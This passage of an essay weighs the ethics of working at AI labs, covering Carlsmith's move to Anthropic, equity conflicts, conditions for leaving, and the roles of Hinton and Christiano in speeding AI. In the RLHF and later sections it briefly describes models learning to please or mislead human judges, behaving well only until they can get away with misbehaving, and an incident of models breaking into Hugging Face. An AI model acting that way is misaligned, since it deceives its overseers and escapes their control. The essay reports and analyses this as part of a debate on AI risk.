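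Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who writes Claude's values makes Anthropic 0.1 per cent more effective, and that the writing itself does 3 units of good. Suppose also that a pretraining researcher makes the company 0.5 per cent more effective, and that her work has no other effect.

| | Company does 1,000 units of net harm | Company does 1,000 units of net good |
|---|---|---|
| Writes Claude's values | −1 + 3 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
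| Improves pretraining | −5 | 5 |

The researcher can't apply Carlsmith's conclusion about his own job to hers, because she does good only if the company does, while the writer does some good regardless. She has to rely on his judgement of Anthropic, which is the part he is unsure about.

A job can do good and still be wrong to take, and Carlsmith responds to this concern with an intuition rather than an argument. He knows several people who work on safety inside institutions that he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and it seems to him that they are right to be there. He feels the same about Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic. Someone with a stricter view of complicity may suspect him of judging his friends too leniently. Kutz would count the writer of Claude's values as a participant in whatever Anthropic does, because shaping how Claude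 behaves is part of making the product. Lepora and Goodin are more lenient, since they think a person can be right to contribute to a wrong as long as she admits that she is contributing, which Carlsmith does at length.

### Whether to stop when others won't

Carlsmith does not think that better medicine or economic growth justifies building superintelligence with today's understanding of how to do it safely. He thinks this is probably true even for someone entirely selfish. About 0.7 per cent of the world's people die each year, so waiting three years adds at most 2.1 percentage points to an average person's chance of dying before a cure arrives. If those three years cut her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5, she should wait. The calculation favours not waiting for a ninety-year-old, or for anyone who puts the initial risk of catastrophe below 2 per cent.

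The only justification he finds viable is that someone else might build superintelligence anyway. This is the older chemist's argument to George, applied to a whole company, and game theory suggests an objection to it. Suppose each of two labs does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer stopping together to racing together. In this prisoner's dilemma, both labs race if each considers only its own choice. Some philosophers think a lab should instead choose the policy it would want every lab that reasons the same way to follow. If its rival does reason the same way, the two will probably make the same choice, so it should stop. On this view, Anthropic should shut down and hope the other labs reason the same way.

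Carlsmith replies in a footnote that a policy for like-minded labs doesn't cover every racer. Some racers, and some companies that might enter the race, profess beliefs and intentions which suggest that they would carry on even if everyone else agreed to stop, so their choice doesn't vary with Anthropic's. One could act on what these racers would do if they had wiser views, but he finds this less natural.

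His reply weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Suppose five labs are racing, three of them reason alike, and the other two will race regardless. The three must then compare a race among five labs with a race between the two least cooperative ones. If those two are as fast as the rest and the three stop, the world gets the same technology at about the same time from less careful people. But if the two have been copying most of their progress from the other three, the race slows a good deal when the three stop.

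Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, doesn't think the race is a prisoner's dilemma. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he thinks that many developers don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and that little would change if the worried ones withdrew. This argument is more convincing for a company in the middle of the field than for one at the front, whose rivals hurry to keep up with it.

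The policy argument seems to deserve more attention from researchers than from companies. A few hundred people who worry about AI have read the same essays and trust their own intentions, and many of them get offers from the same lab, so their choices are probably correlated. If each decides that her own job would be an exception, the company ends up with much of the field's talent. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on making this worse. He might defend a narrower policy of joining only for jobs aimed at reducing the danger, which would allow his job but not a pretraining researcher's.

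### Reasons to do capability work

The simplest defence of capability work is that AI will do great good. Researchers can use this defence if they think haste adds so little to the risk of extinction that the lives AI saves outweigh the added risk. A researcher who shares Carlsmith's estimate of the danger can't use it, and needs a defence that holds even if AI is dangerous.

One such defence is that careful developers should stay in front. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy on when it would hold back dangerous models, which seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. A company with weak models would probably have had fewer imitators. If careful companies need strong models to have this influence, the people who make the models strong deserve some credit for that influence.

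This defence depends on the company staying careful. In 2026 Anthropic revised the same policy. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the revision, the company is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. If a careful company matches whatever the least careful one does, its lead protects the world less than the defence assumes, though an optimist can say that holding back would achieve little once such a model is out. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company has sought to create a "race to the top" on safety and remains true to its vision.

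Some people also argue that faster progress now could make the transition gentler later. The world's stock of AI chips keeps growing, so if researchers hold back for five years and then resume, the accumulated hardware may let them advance so quickly that nobody has time to study the models in between. But companies buy chips largely because models keep improving, so slower research might also mean fewer data centres and less accumulated hardware.

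A third defence of capability work is that it gives a researcher skills, contacts and a reputation that she can later use for safety work. This argument was stronger when people expected to have decades. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies could automate their own research within a few years. If a researcher spends four years on pretraining before moving to safety, most of the important decisions may already have been made. Anyone a frontier lab would hire for machine-learning research is also probably good enough already to do useful research elsewhere.

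Capability researchers may also make better witnesses than safety researchers. They see more of what the company is building, and executives find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a worried safety researcher. But labs tend to keep their most sensitive information among senior staff, so a new recruit may never see the thing she hoped to warn about, and if she does speak out publicly, she can usually do it only once.

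### Advice by type of job

80,000 Hours gives different advice for different jobs at the same company. It recommends considering safety research, work on policies for releasing models safely, some governance research, and information security, which includes preventing model theft. It thinks people can do good in these jobs even if the company makes the world more dangerous. For instance, protecting powerful models is probably useful however irresponsible their owner is. Most other jobs, including engineering, sales, fundraising and human resources, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI progress. It recommends "steering clear" of these unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders and structure enough to feel really good about helping it.

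Its rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of the main effects is to speed progress towards AI that would transform the world, at least until people know how to build such AI safely. Pretraining falls under this rule almost by definition. It calls the rule "pretty reasonable" but allows exceptions for work that reduces risk more than it speeds progress, and for work at an unusually responsible company that might make the field safer by leading it.

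80,000 Hours first published this advice in June 2023 and began revising it in May 2024, because events over the past year had made it more concerned about these companies. The revised article is dated August 2024, and still carried that date in September 2026. Parts of it are now out of date. It describes post-training as less likely than larger training runs to bring transformative AI closer, but developers have since come to rely on post-training for much of their progress. A post-training engineer who is reassured by the article is therefore relying on a description of the field that is more than two years old.

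80,000 Hours' later advice is more urgent, but doesn't replace these distinctions. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announces that the organisation will stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI progress that year made work on AI look far more important by comparison. *What should you do next?* tells people already inside the labs that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". One of its examples is Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance work and had to leave the lab to become chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

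Experts disagree much more than a single article of advice suggests. In 2023 or earlier, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. Eleven answered, all anonymously. One thought it unacceptable to publish capability advances, or even to show off results that might excite newcomers. This person advised working only for companies that don't push the frontier and that keep their research private. Another thought capability research was acceptable only as a by-product of safety work, and only if it was kept private.

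The second expert gave a numerical reason. Suppose that a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without a human-level AI system to study and 10 years with one, and that humanity has only five years between building such a system and destroying itself. Those five years are enough to solve half the problem. The other half requires 10 years of work before the system arrives, so a researcher who brings it forward permanently takes away time for that work. This holds only if the problem requires years of sequential thinking. If it requires experiments on advanced models instead, faster progress does less harm.

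At the other end, one expert thought the community worried too much about speeding things up, since one engineer usually makes little difference. Another noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person is an increase of 1/6,000. That fraction understates the effect of someone joining a frontier lab, because most of those authors weren't building the largest models. A third expert thought capability work at a large lab was probably good if the researcher helped the leading labs trust one another. If the researcher lowered one lab's estimate of the chance that another will betray it, a drop of a tenth of a percentage point might be too little to justify the work, one point would be significant, and ten would be more than enough. Few researchers could measure their effect this way, and the expert advised anyone who can't judge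 it to stay out of capability research.

Several answers fell in between and depended on seniority, so a new PhD and someone with ten years of pretraining experience should expect different answers from the same people. Two experts were fairly relaxed about people who join to learn, though one of them approved only if they keep friends who worry about AI. The other disapproved of fundraising and publicity jobs, because they help the lab a lot and teach little that is useful for safety.

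### Objections to joining at all

Some critics think that even safety jobs at a lab do more harm than good, partly because safety staff lend the company credibility. Idealistic recruits see respected people working there, and regulators may see less need for strict rules. A careers organisation adds to that credibility when it lists the lab's vacancies among jobs that help the world. Carlsmith responded by making the limits of his endorsement public. His essay says he feels more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors, but doesn't endorse everything it does. This probably works for the few thousand people who read such essays, but most people who hear that a prominent critic of AI companies has joined one will never learn about his reservations.

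The credibility Anthropic gains from employing safety researchers may be declining anyway. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If that view spreads, safety staff will add less to the company's credibility and will be harder to hire.

Critics also object that safety work speeds up products, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. 80,000 Hours grants this but guesses that much of the research still reduces risk overall. Critics reply that the company chooses which research to fund, and will prefer the kind that helps its next release. A safety researcher can test whether this is true of her own job by seeing if the company adopts her results that improve the product and ignores those that would delay it.

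A related objection is that people worried about AI could do more outside the labs. Carlsmith has written a great deal about AI risk, and one critic suggested that he would do better as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Labs have strong incentives to resist anything that restrains them, so it seems odd to work for restraint from inside one. Carlsmith replies that restraint mostly gives people more time, and that somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. He also thinks labs can help with restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting the right laws. But he doesn't know the details of Anthropic's lobbying, and he suspects that he would push harder for regulation than it does. His reply therefore makes a better case for doing safety research at a lab than for pursuing political restraint from there.

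The harshest critics think people who work at the labs deserve moral stigma. They argue that people judge other people, not just abstract risks, so nobody will believe a man who says a company may kill everyone's children and then has dinner with its engineers as if nothing were wrong. They think polite persuasion has failed for a decade, and that pay is now so high that staff ignore their own qualms. They would lift the stigma for anyone who leaves and tells the public what they saw.

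People who share these critics' fears have replied that one should condemn the work and not the person. Calling someone evil makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually, and the accusation is hard to take back if it turns out to be wrong. An OpenAI employee who works on safety said that comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk to the people making them. That is only one person's reaction, and stigma might still deter students who haven't yet chosen a career. But it would probably drive away the most conscientious staff first, and losing them is unlikely to make a company safer. Stigma also falls on all lab workers alike, though a security engineer who guards a model does very different work from a researcher who makes it more powerful.

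### Colleagues, speech and money

A researcher who joins a lab to do good also has to trust her own judgement once she is there. Carlsmith worries that a lab can be an echo chamber. He published his main views before he joined, which makes it easier for him and others to see if they change, and he plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with his colleagues. He doesn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they may have good arguments. A new pretraining researcher who has never written down her views will find it harder to tell whether she was persuaded by her colleagues' arguments or just got used to their opinions.

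He also negotiated what he could say in public. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his own work there. He can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the company's communications staff informed of what he plans to write about AI. He expects some friction, including social pressure that no agreement can remove, and says that being unable to write as much as he wants would be a strong reason to leave. Most new employees have no public following and probably can't get such terms.

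Money is another problem. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, base salaries for Anthropic's staff software engineers range from $350,000 to $850,000, before any equity. The equity is the harder problem because its value depends on the company's success. In his essay, Carlsmith said he would arrange his life so that he could afford to leave and could afford for the shares to lose their value.

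A reader asked under the essay why Carlsmith was taking equity. Someone who assesses Claude's character, the reader argued, should not stand to lose a fortune if he finds that further training is unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected his decisions, and that he never thought about his shares when he argued for something costly to the company. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee conceded this, but thought that his friends, his status and the pleasure of being in the know biased him far more than his shares did. If he is right, giving up equity would solve only a small part of the problem, though one of the easier parts to solve.

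Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing equity would do much to remove it. But he said there was too much money at stake to turn it down casually. He wanted to be able to give some away, and he also mentioned his own security, his family, perhaps having children, and funding his projects. He acknowledged that not all of these reasons were altruistic. He decided to accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it, and give it up later if that seemed right.

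He was also unsure what the general rule should be. Labs could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash at the same total value. Without such a change, safety staff who refuse equity take a very large pay cut, and researchers who care about both safety and money may choose capability work instead. This is a good reason not to demand that every safety researcher refuse equity, but a weaker reason to exempt someone whose job is to say whether a model's values are safe, because outsiders need to be able to trust his answer.

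### What the share offering changed

Carlsmith postponed his decision about his equity when the shares were worth much less. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), Anthropic was arranging for some staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $350 billion or more. When it sold shares to the public that November, the price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, more than four times as much. New shares would have diluted a typical holding somewhat, but equity that someone had put off giving up that winter would still have been worth several times as much by the autumn.

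International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports an average stake of about $44 million per worker at the offering price, though early employees raise that average. One firm estimated that 96 per cent of the staff held more than $1 million, while another estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity. If a delayed release lowered the share price by 10 per cent, a person with the average stake would lose $4.4 million, and someone with $1 million would lose $100,000. Anyone who argues for the delay has to do so in front of colleagues who can work out how much they would lose.

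Anthropic's staff can't remove their financial interest in the company by selling all their shares at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company's first quarterly results. To sell the rest, most employees must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many of them. These rules stop an employee who sees a frightening test result from selling before the public hears of it. But she will still own most of her shares if she makes the result public, so she will lose money if her warning brings the price down. She can reduce this conflict of interest by scheduling regular sales well before she has anything to warn about.

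Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict either. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for every one pledged. Later recruits, who would include Carlsmith, can pledge up to a quarter, and the company matches them one for one. An early employee who pledges $5 million in shares directs $20 million to charity. If the price falls by a tenth before the charity can sell, the charity loses $2 million. A generous employee may find it harder than a selfish employee would to argue against a profitable release, because she can tell herself that the money is for poor children.

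Anthropic's leaders have noticed the problem. Free Press Journal, citing Axios, reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question may put off a few people who care only about money. But candidates can guess the answer the company wants, and they give it before they have any shares to lose.

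Equity may matter most in a dispute among those who control Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect the company's mission, can appoint four of its seven directors. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders, acting together, can dissolve the trust with the support of a majority of voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over, say, whether to delay a model for more tests. An employee with voting shares would then help decide the outcome while having a large financial interest in one side.

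### Conditions for leaving

A researcher who expects her judgement to drift can decide in advance what would make her leave. Carlsmith's conditions are fairly loose. He says he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake, and he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should unilaterally drop out of the race and turn to safety research and advocacy. The essay gives no test for whether that time has come, and a reader asked what would show it. Carlsmith thinks he is more likely to leave because he finds something better to do than because he decides it is wrong to work for an AI company.

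Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, has described in more detail what he would do if he ran an AI company. He would not stop at any particular level of capability, and he doesn't believe he can draw a line in advance. If he had a strong case that a model wasn't trying to take over the world, he would see no good reason to pause, however powerful it was. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop and turn to safety research. If a model might be able to take over and might want to, he would ask what a pause could achieve. He would pause if that would lead other companies to stop or governments to act, but he seems to think there would be little point if everyone would laugh and carry on.

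This is sensible advice for a chief executive, but it doesn't protect anyone from drifting. Most of the hard decisions will probably fall in the middle, where the answer depends on a political forecast, and a company that profits from carrying on will tend to forecast that a pause would fail. Karnofsky also has an unusual personal stake, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, according to a disclosure by 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder he co-founded. NPR puts each Anthropic co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion. His argument may still be right, but someone in his position needs conditions that others can check more than most people do.

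One Anthropic employee wrote down firmer conditions before joining and added others later. They include leaving if the company abolishes the trust without a good replacement, or if it seriously or wilfully violates its own safety policy or misleads the public about it. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. The first condition is a good one because anyone can see whether the trust still exists. The 2026 revision of the policy exposed a weakness in the second, which is that a company can avoid a violation by changing its policy before it acts. The employee thought the new policy was better than the old one, so didn't treat the change as a reason to leave. That may well be correct, but someone whose judgement had drifted would probably have said the same.

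A researcher can guard against this by keeping a copy of the policy from when she joined, and by asking a friend outside the company to judge whether a change breaks the promise she was relying on. She can also review her decision in her fifth month, when she will know a good deal about the company but won't yet have any vested equity. Anthropic staff must stay for six months before any of their equity vests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

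## Geoffrey Hinton and human feedback: research whose uses came later

Carlsmith had studied the dangers of AI for years before he joined a lab. Many of the people whose ideas made today's models possible had thought much less about where those ideas might lead. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks because he wanted to understand how the brain learns. Paul Christiano did think about the dangers and wanted to make AI systems safer, but his work helped turn language models into products that companies now race to improve.

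### Hinton's regret

Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. Hinton worked on them for decades while most computer scientists thought them hopeless. He worked part-time at Google for ten years and left in the spring of 2023, as CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* reports. According to Fortune (2023), he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He gave up less by leaving than Rotblat did. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), he says he had always planned to retire at 75 and timed his exit so that he could speak freely.

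Hinton has described his regret in much the same way ever since. Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) quotes him distinguishing guilt over something you knew you shouldn't do from regret over something you would do again but that may turn out badly. He says he feels only that regret. Sun's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he explained that he had expected AI to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that by November 2026 he was saying we might have been better off never developing AI.

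Hinton's own remarks complicate this account. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation at a meeting in London between Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had just written a book on superintelligence. Hinton said that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter asked whether people could control an AI, and Hinton said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

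So eight years before he left Google, Hinton knew about both misuse and loss of control, but he was mistaken about when AI would arrive. He told Bostrom it would be "no sooner than 2070", and in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) he says he always thought people could worry about superintelligence later. This partly excuses him, because a danger 55 years away leaves time to prepare. But he had some reason to doubt his date. The New Yorker reports that Richard Sutton, another prominent AI researcher, put the chance of AI by 2030 at 25 per cent. In late 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT had predicted that machines would need at least twenty more years to describe a picture's contents, and a month later Google announced a system that could do it.

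Hinton's other defence is that he was replaceable. He told Sun's interviewer that science would have waited a long time without Newton or Einstein, but that without him AI might have come "a week or two" later. His own history makes this doubtful, because if nearly everyone thought neural networks were hopeless, there can't have been many people ready to take his place. He also says in the Nobel interview that without each other, he and Terry Sejnowski would not have found the theory of Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network for which Hinton shared the prize. The best argument for his estimate is that neural networks began to work well only around 2010, when researchers got enough data and cheap video-game processors, so an idea that came a few years late might have delayed AI very little.

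### How human feedback works

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. If someone asks such a model a question, it may reply with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to give answers that people prefer. First, people look at pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. A standard formula turns the scores into a prediction:

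probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the choices people made. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method's main weakness is that it rewards whatever looks good to the judges, so a model can learn to please or mislead them.

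Christiano began this work at OpenAI in 2017. Christiano (2023) writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that having people judge what an AI does is the simplest plausible way to make it do what people want, but that most researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical. He expected the simple version to have problems with more capable systems, because people can't easily judge what those systems do, and the systems might behave well only until they could get away with behaving badly. He wanted to get it working so that researchers could move on to fixing those problems. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people's judgements rather than simulated ones.

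The team finished its first project on language models in 2019. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback. A commenter on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* cites a UBS study that estimated ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

### Did the safety research do net harm?

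Christiano wrote his assessment of the work on human feedback in January 2023, when many safety researchers blamed ChatGPT for starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He still thought the work had done more good than harm. He argued that researchers can't study the hard problems of human feedback until somebody has built the easy version. He also thought that human feedback had mattered little to companies' profits so far, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He believed companies would have developed it anyway once it did matter.

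In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over the period. If the figure was 0.3 per cent over four years, that is:

0.003 × 4 × 365 ≈ 4 days

His main critic in the comments thought this was far too low. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, 2 to 5 per cent of his rough figure for the total, and credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion on that broad definition of investment, but they still disagreed about how much time it saved.

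| Who made the estimate | What sped AI up | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | His whole career | A week or two |
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| The critic | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

These figures are guesses, and they don't fit together well. It would be surprising if Hinton's whole career had mattered only two or three times as much as a few years of Christiano's. A few days of haste is not obviously small, either. In the calculation about the Dresden crews, each year of haste added one percentage point to the risk of extinction. On that assumption, four days would add about 900,000 expected deaths.

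Christiano would reply that the harm depends on which days are lost. If human feedback brought forward public alarm about AI as well as AI itself, it removed a few days from a period like 2018, when hardly anyone was working on the dangers. Losing a week then does much less harm than losing a week just before the most dangerous systems arrive, when thousands of people may be studying them.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because companies would have developed human feedback anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the good. He added that his team did the work before it was commercially important, so if companies would have developed the method as soon as they needed it, safety researchers gained several years and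 companies gained very little. The commenter doubted this because, when ChatGPT came out, the only other lab trying to build more capable models that had its own system for human feedback was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

Later events mostly support the critic on the commercial point. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that was hostile to some users. The critic took it as a sign of what companies would have sold without human feedback. But this relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Human feedback then became standard in training chatbots, so Christiano seems to have underestimated its value to companies. But he may have been right that companies would soon have found it, or something like it, themselves.

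His hopes for safety are harder to assess. Chatbots behave better than raw pretrained models, but OpenAI's models still broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI traced this partly to its own training. Christiano had never claimed that human feedback would solve the hard problems. Amodei, who encouraged the work, said in September 2026 that developers must improve their models more slowly, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*. That suggests the time lost to haste was more valuable than it looked in 2018, though it doesn't show how much of the haste came from human feedback. Christiano thought the stronger criticism was that safety researchers had helped to train large language models at all.

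### Recklessness and negligence

Scientists sometimes say that they only develop a technology and society decides how to use it. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *The moral responsibilities of scientists* (2003), argues that being a scientist doesn't exempt anyone from the moral duties that everyone has, including the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others by accident. In Upworthy Science's *Who’s Responsible If a Scientist’s Work Is Used for Harm?*, she calls scientists negligent if they don't think about the plausible unintended effects of their work, and reckless if they recognise such effects but do nothing about them.

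Douglas doesn't expect scientists to predict the future. She draws on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines recklessness as knowingly taking an unreasonable risk and negligence as taking one without realising it. A surgeon who knows that one patient in a thousand will die under anaesthetic isn't reckless if the patients need the operation and she prepares for emergencies.

In the 1980s Hinton was probably neither negligent nor reckless. Alan Turing had suggested in the early 1950s that machines might one day outsmart people, but nobody could plausibly explain how the tiny networks of the 1980s would lead to a catastrophe. Hinton's position in the 2015 conversation is harder to defend. He recognised that governments might use AI to terrorise people and gave the pleasure of discovery as his reason for carrying on, which sounds reckless. But he also expected great benefits for medicine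 and education, and thought there were decades left in which to find safeguards. If those beliefs were reasonable, the risk may have been reasonable too. Negligence is the more natural charge on loss of control, because he had noticed the problem and put off thinking about it.

Christiano can't fairly be called negligent, because the critic says the two of them had argued about the commercial effects of human feedback before ChatGPT came out. He could still be called reckless if his low estimate of those effects was unreasonable at the time. Thinking carefully about the dangers can expose a researcher to a worse accusation than never thinking about them, which may seem unfair, but it also lets the researcher change the project or explain why the risk is worth taking, as Christiano did at length.

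### Intended harm and side effects

Neither man wanted to cause a catastrophe. This matters morally according to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas. The doctrine allows an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve his pain even if it might shorten his life, but she may not kill him to end the pain.

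Hinton easily meets the conditions about intention. Whether the good was important enough depends on which of his explanations we accept, because better medicine might justify a serious risk but one man's enjoyment of discovery could not.

Christiano's plan would still have worked if companies had ignored human feedback, because he wanted to study how people can oversee AI. The commercial race was therefore a side effect rather than something he intended. But he also argued that without human feedback, people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would later have come in a more sudden jump. He therefore counted some of the haste as a benefit, so he can't excuse that part as an unwanted side effect and has to show that gradual progress is safer.

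The conditions about intention excuse almost everyone at a lab, because hardly anyone there intends harm. A stricter version helps distinguish among them. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must avoid aiming at civilians and also try to reduce the danger to them, even at some sacrifice to themselves. By this standard, a pretraining researcher who foresees misuse should be willing to give something up to prevent it, such as by accepting a month's delay to her project while colleagues work on safeguards.

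### Moral luck

Hinton worked on neural networks when most of the field was trying to write down the rules of thought as operations on symbols. A researcher in that majority might also have hoped to build machines as clever as people, and thought as little as Hinton did about the consequences. The difference between them would largely be that he was right about how to build AI, yet nobody would ask whether she feels guilty, because her approach failed.

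Bernard Williams, who invented George the chemist, named this problem "moral luck" in 1976. If luck affects how much harm a person causes but not how much blame she deserves, Hinton and the imaginary researcher are equally blameworthy or equally innocent. Someone who accepts this should not treat Hinton's fame as evidence of his guilt, and should also expect more of obscure researchers whose dangerous ideas happened not to work.

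Williams thought that bad luck could also leave a person with what he called agent-regret. In his example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels worse about it than any bystander does, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Agent-regret is close to Hinton's second kind of regret, and it explains how he can say both that he would do the same again and that his life's work makes him "very sad", as The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* reports. A person with this kind of regret may also want to make amends. Hinton says in a documentary that his reputation gives him a duty to speak out, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, and in September 2026 he joined the call to slow AI down, according to WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026).

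It isn't yet clear whether Christiano was lucky or unlucky. He didn't decide to put human feedback into a free chatbot, and he couldn't have known that the chatbot would be so popular. People will probably remember him as far-sighted if the methods that grew out of his work eventually keep powerful AI under control, but they may remember his essay as a rationalisation if those methods only make dangerous systems look safe.

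### What a researcher can still call unforeseeable

A researcher in 2015 had to look for warnings about AI, but in 2026 her employer may publish them in its safety policies and incident reports. A pretraining researcher can't claim she didn't know that a more capable model might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act against its developers' wishes. Hinton goes further, according to Mediafax, and expects a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl this year or next, such as an AI attack that brings down a power system or paralyses finance for a week.

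Reasonable care requires a researcher to notice the kinds of harm her work makes more likely, not to predict a particular attack. But she can't foresee a kind of harm that no one has thought of, and someone working on a general theory of why neural networks learn may have no idea whether it will help safety or capabilities more.

A researcher can also argue that the warnings are wrong. Some companies have a commercial reason to make their products sound powerful, and many experts think the dangers are exaggerated. If she has looked at the evidence and has good reasons to think the risk is small, she isn't reckless, even if she turns out to be mistaken. But she needs to be confident that the risk is very small, not just doubtful that the harm will happen. Hinton says in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* that nobody would get on a bus that had a 10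 per cent chance of crashing.

### Topic, timing and publication

A researcher's first choice is her topic. Some safety researchers thought that Christiano's team should have worked on the problems human feedback wouldn't solve, and left human feedback to product teams, who would need it anyway. Christiano warns against calling a project safety research just because it involves human feedback. He wants researchers to show that the project addresses an important way AI could fail. For example, he recommends work on training AI systems to give correct answers in fields where people can't easily check those answers. Such work could also make a better product, so a researcher should ask who is likely to use her results first.

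Waiting can also be a good choice. Christiano found the argument that he did his work too early the most convincing one against it. He had expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. His team could have spent those years on methods that worked at a smaller scale and returned to human feedback once others had developed it. A researcher can check her own plans for this mistake by asking what her result will allow safety researchers to do in the next year, and what it will allow product teams to do.

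Publication is harder to reverse, because every lab that reads about a method can use it. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, goes further, because anyone can then retrain the model for their own purposes. Hinton calls releasing the weights of large models "crazy". But if a lab keeps a method secret, outside researchers can't find its flaws, and the lab may gain a lead without becoming any safer. One compromise is to publish a flaw and the evidence for it, but leave out details that would mainly help someone build a stronger system.

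One person's silence may achieve little if others are close to the same result. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions secret, but a team in Paris published its results anyway. A researcher who wants to delay a dangerous method therefore has to find out who else is working on it, and may have to persuade them to wait too.

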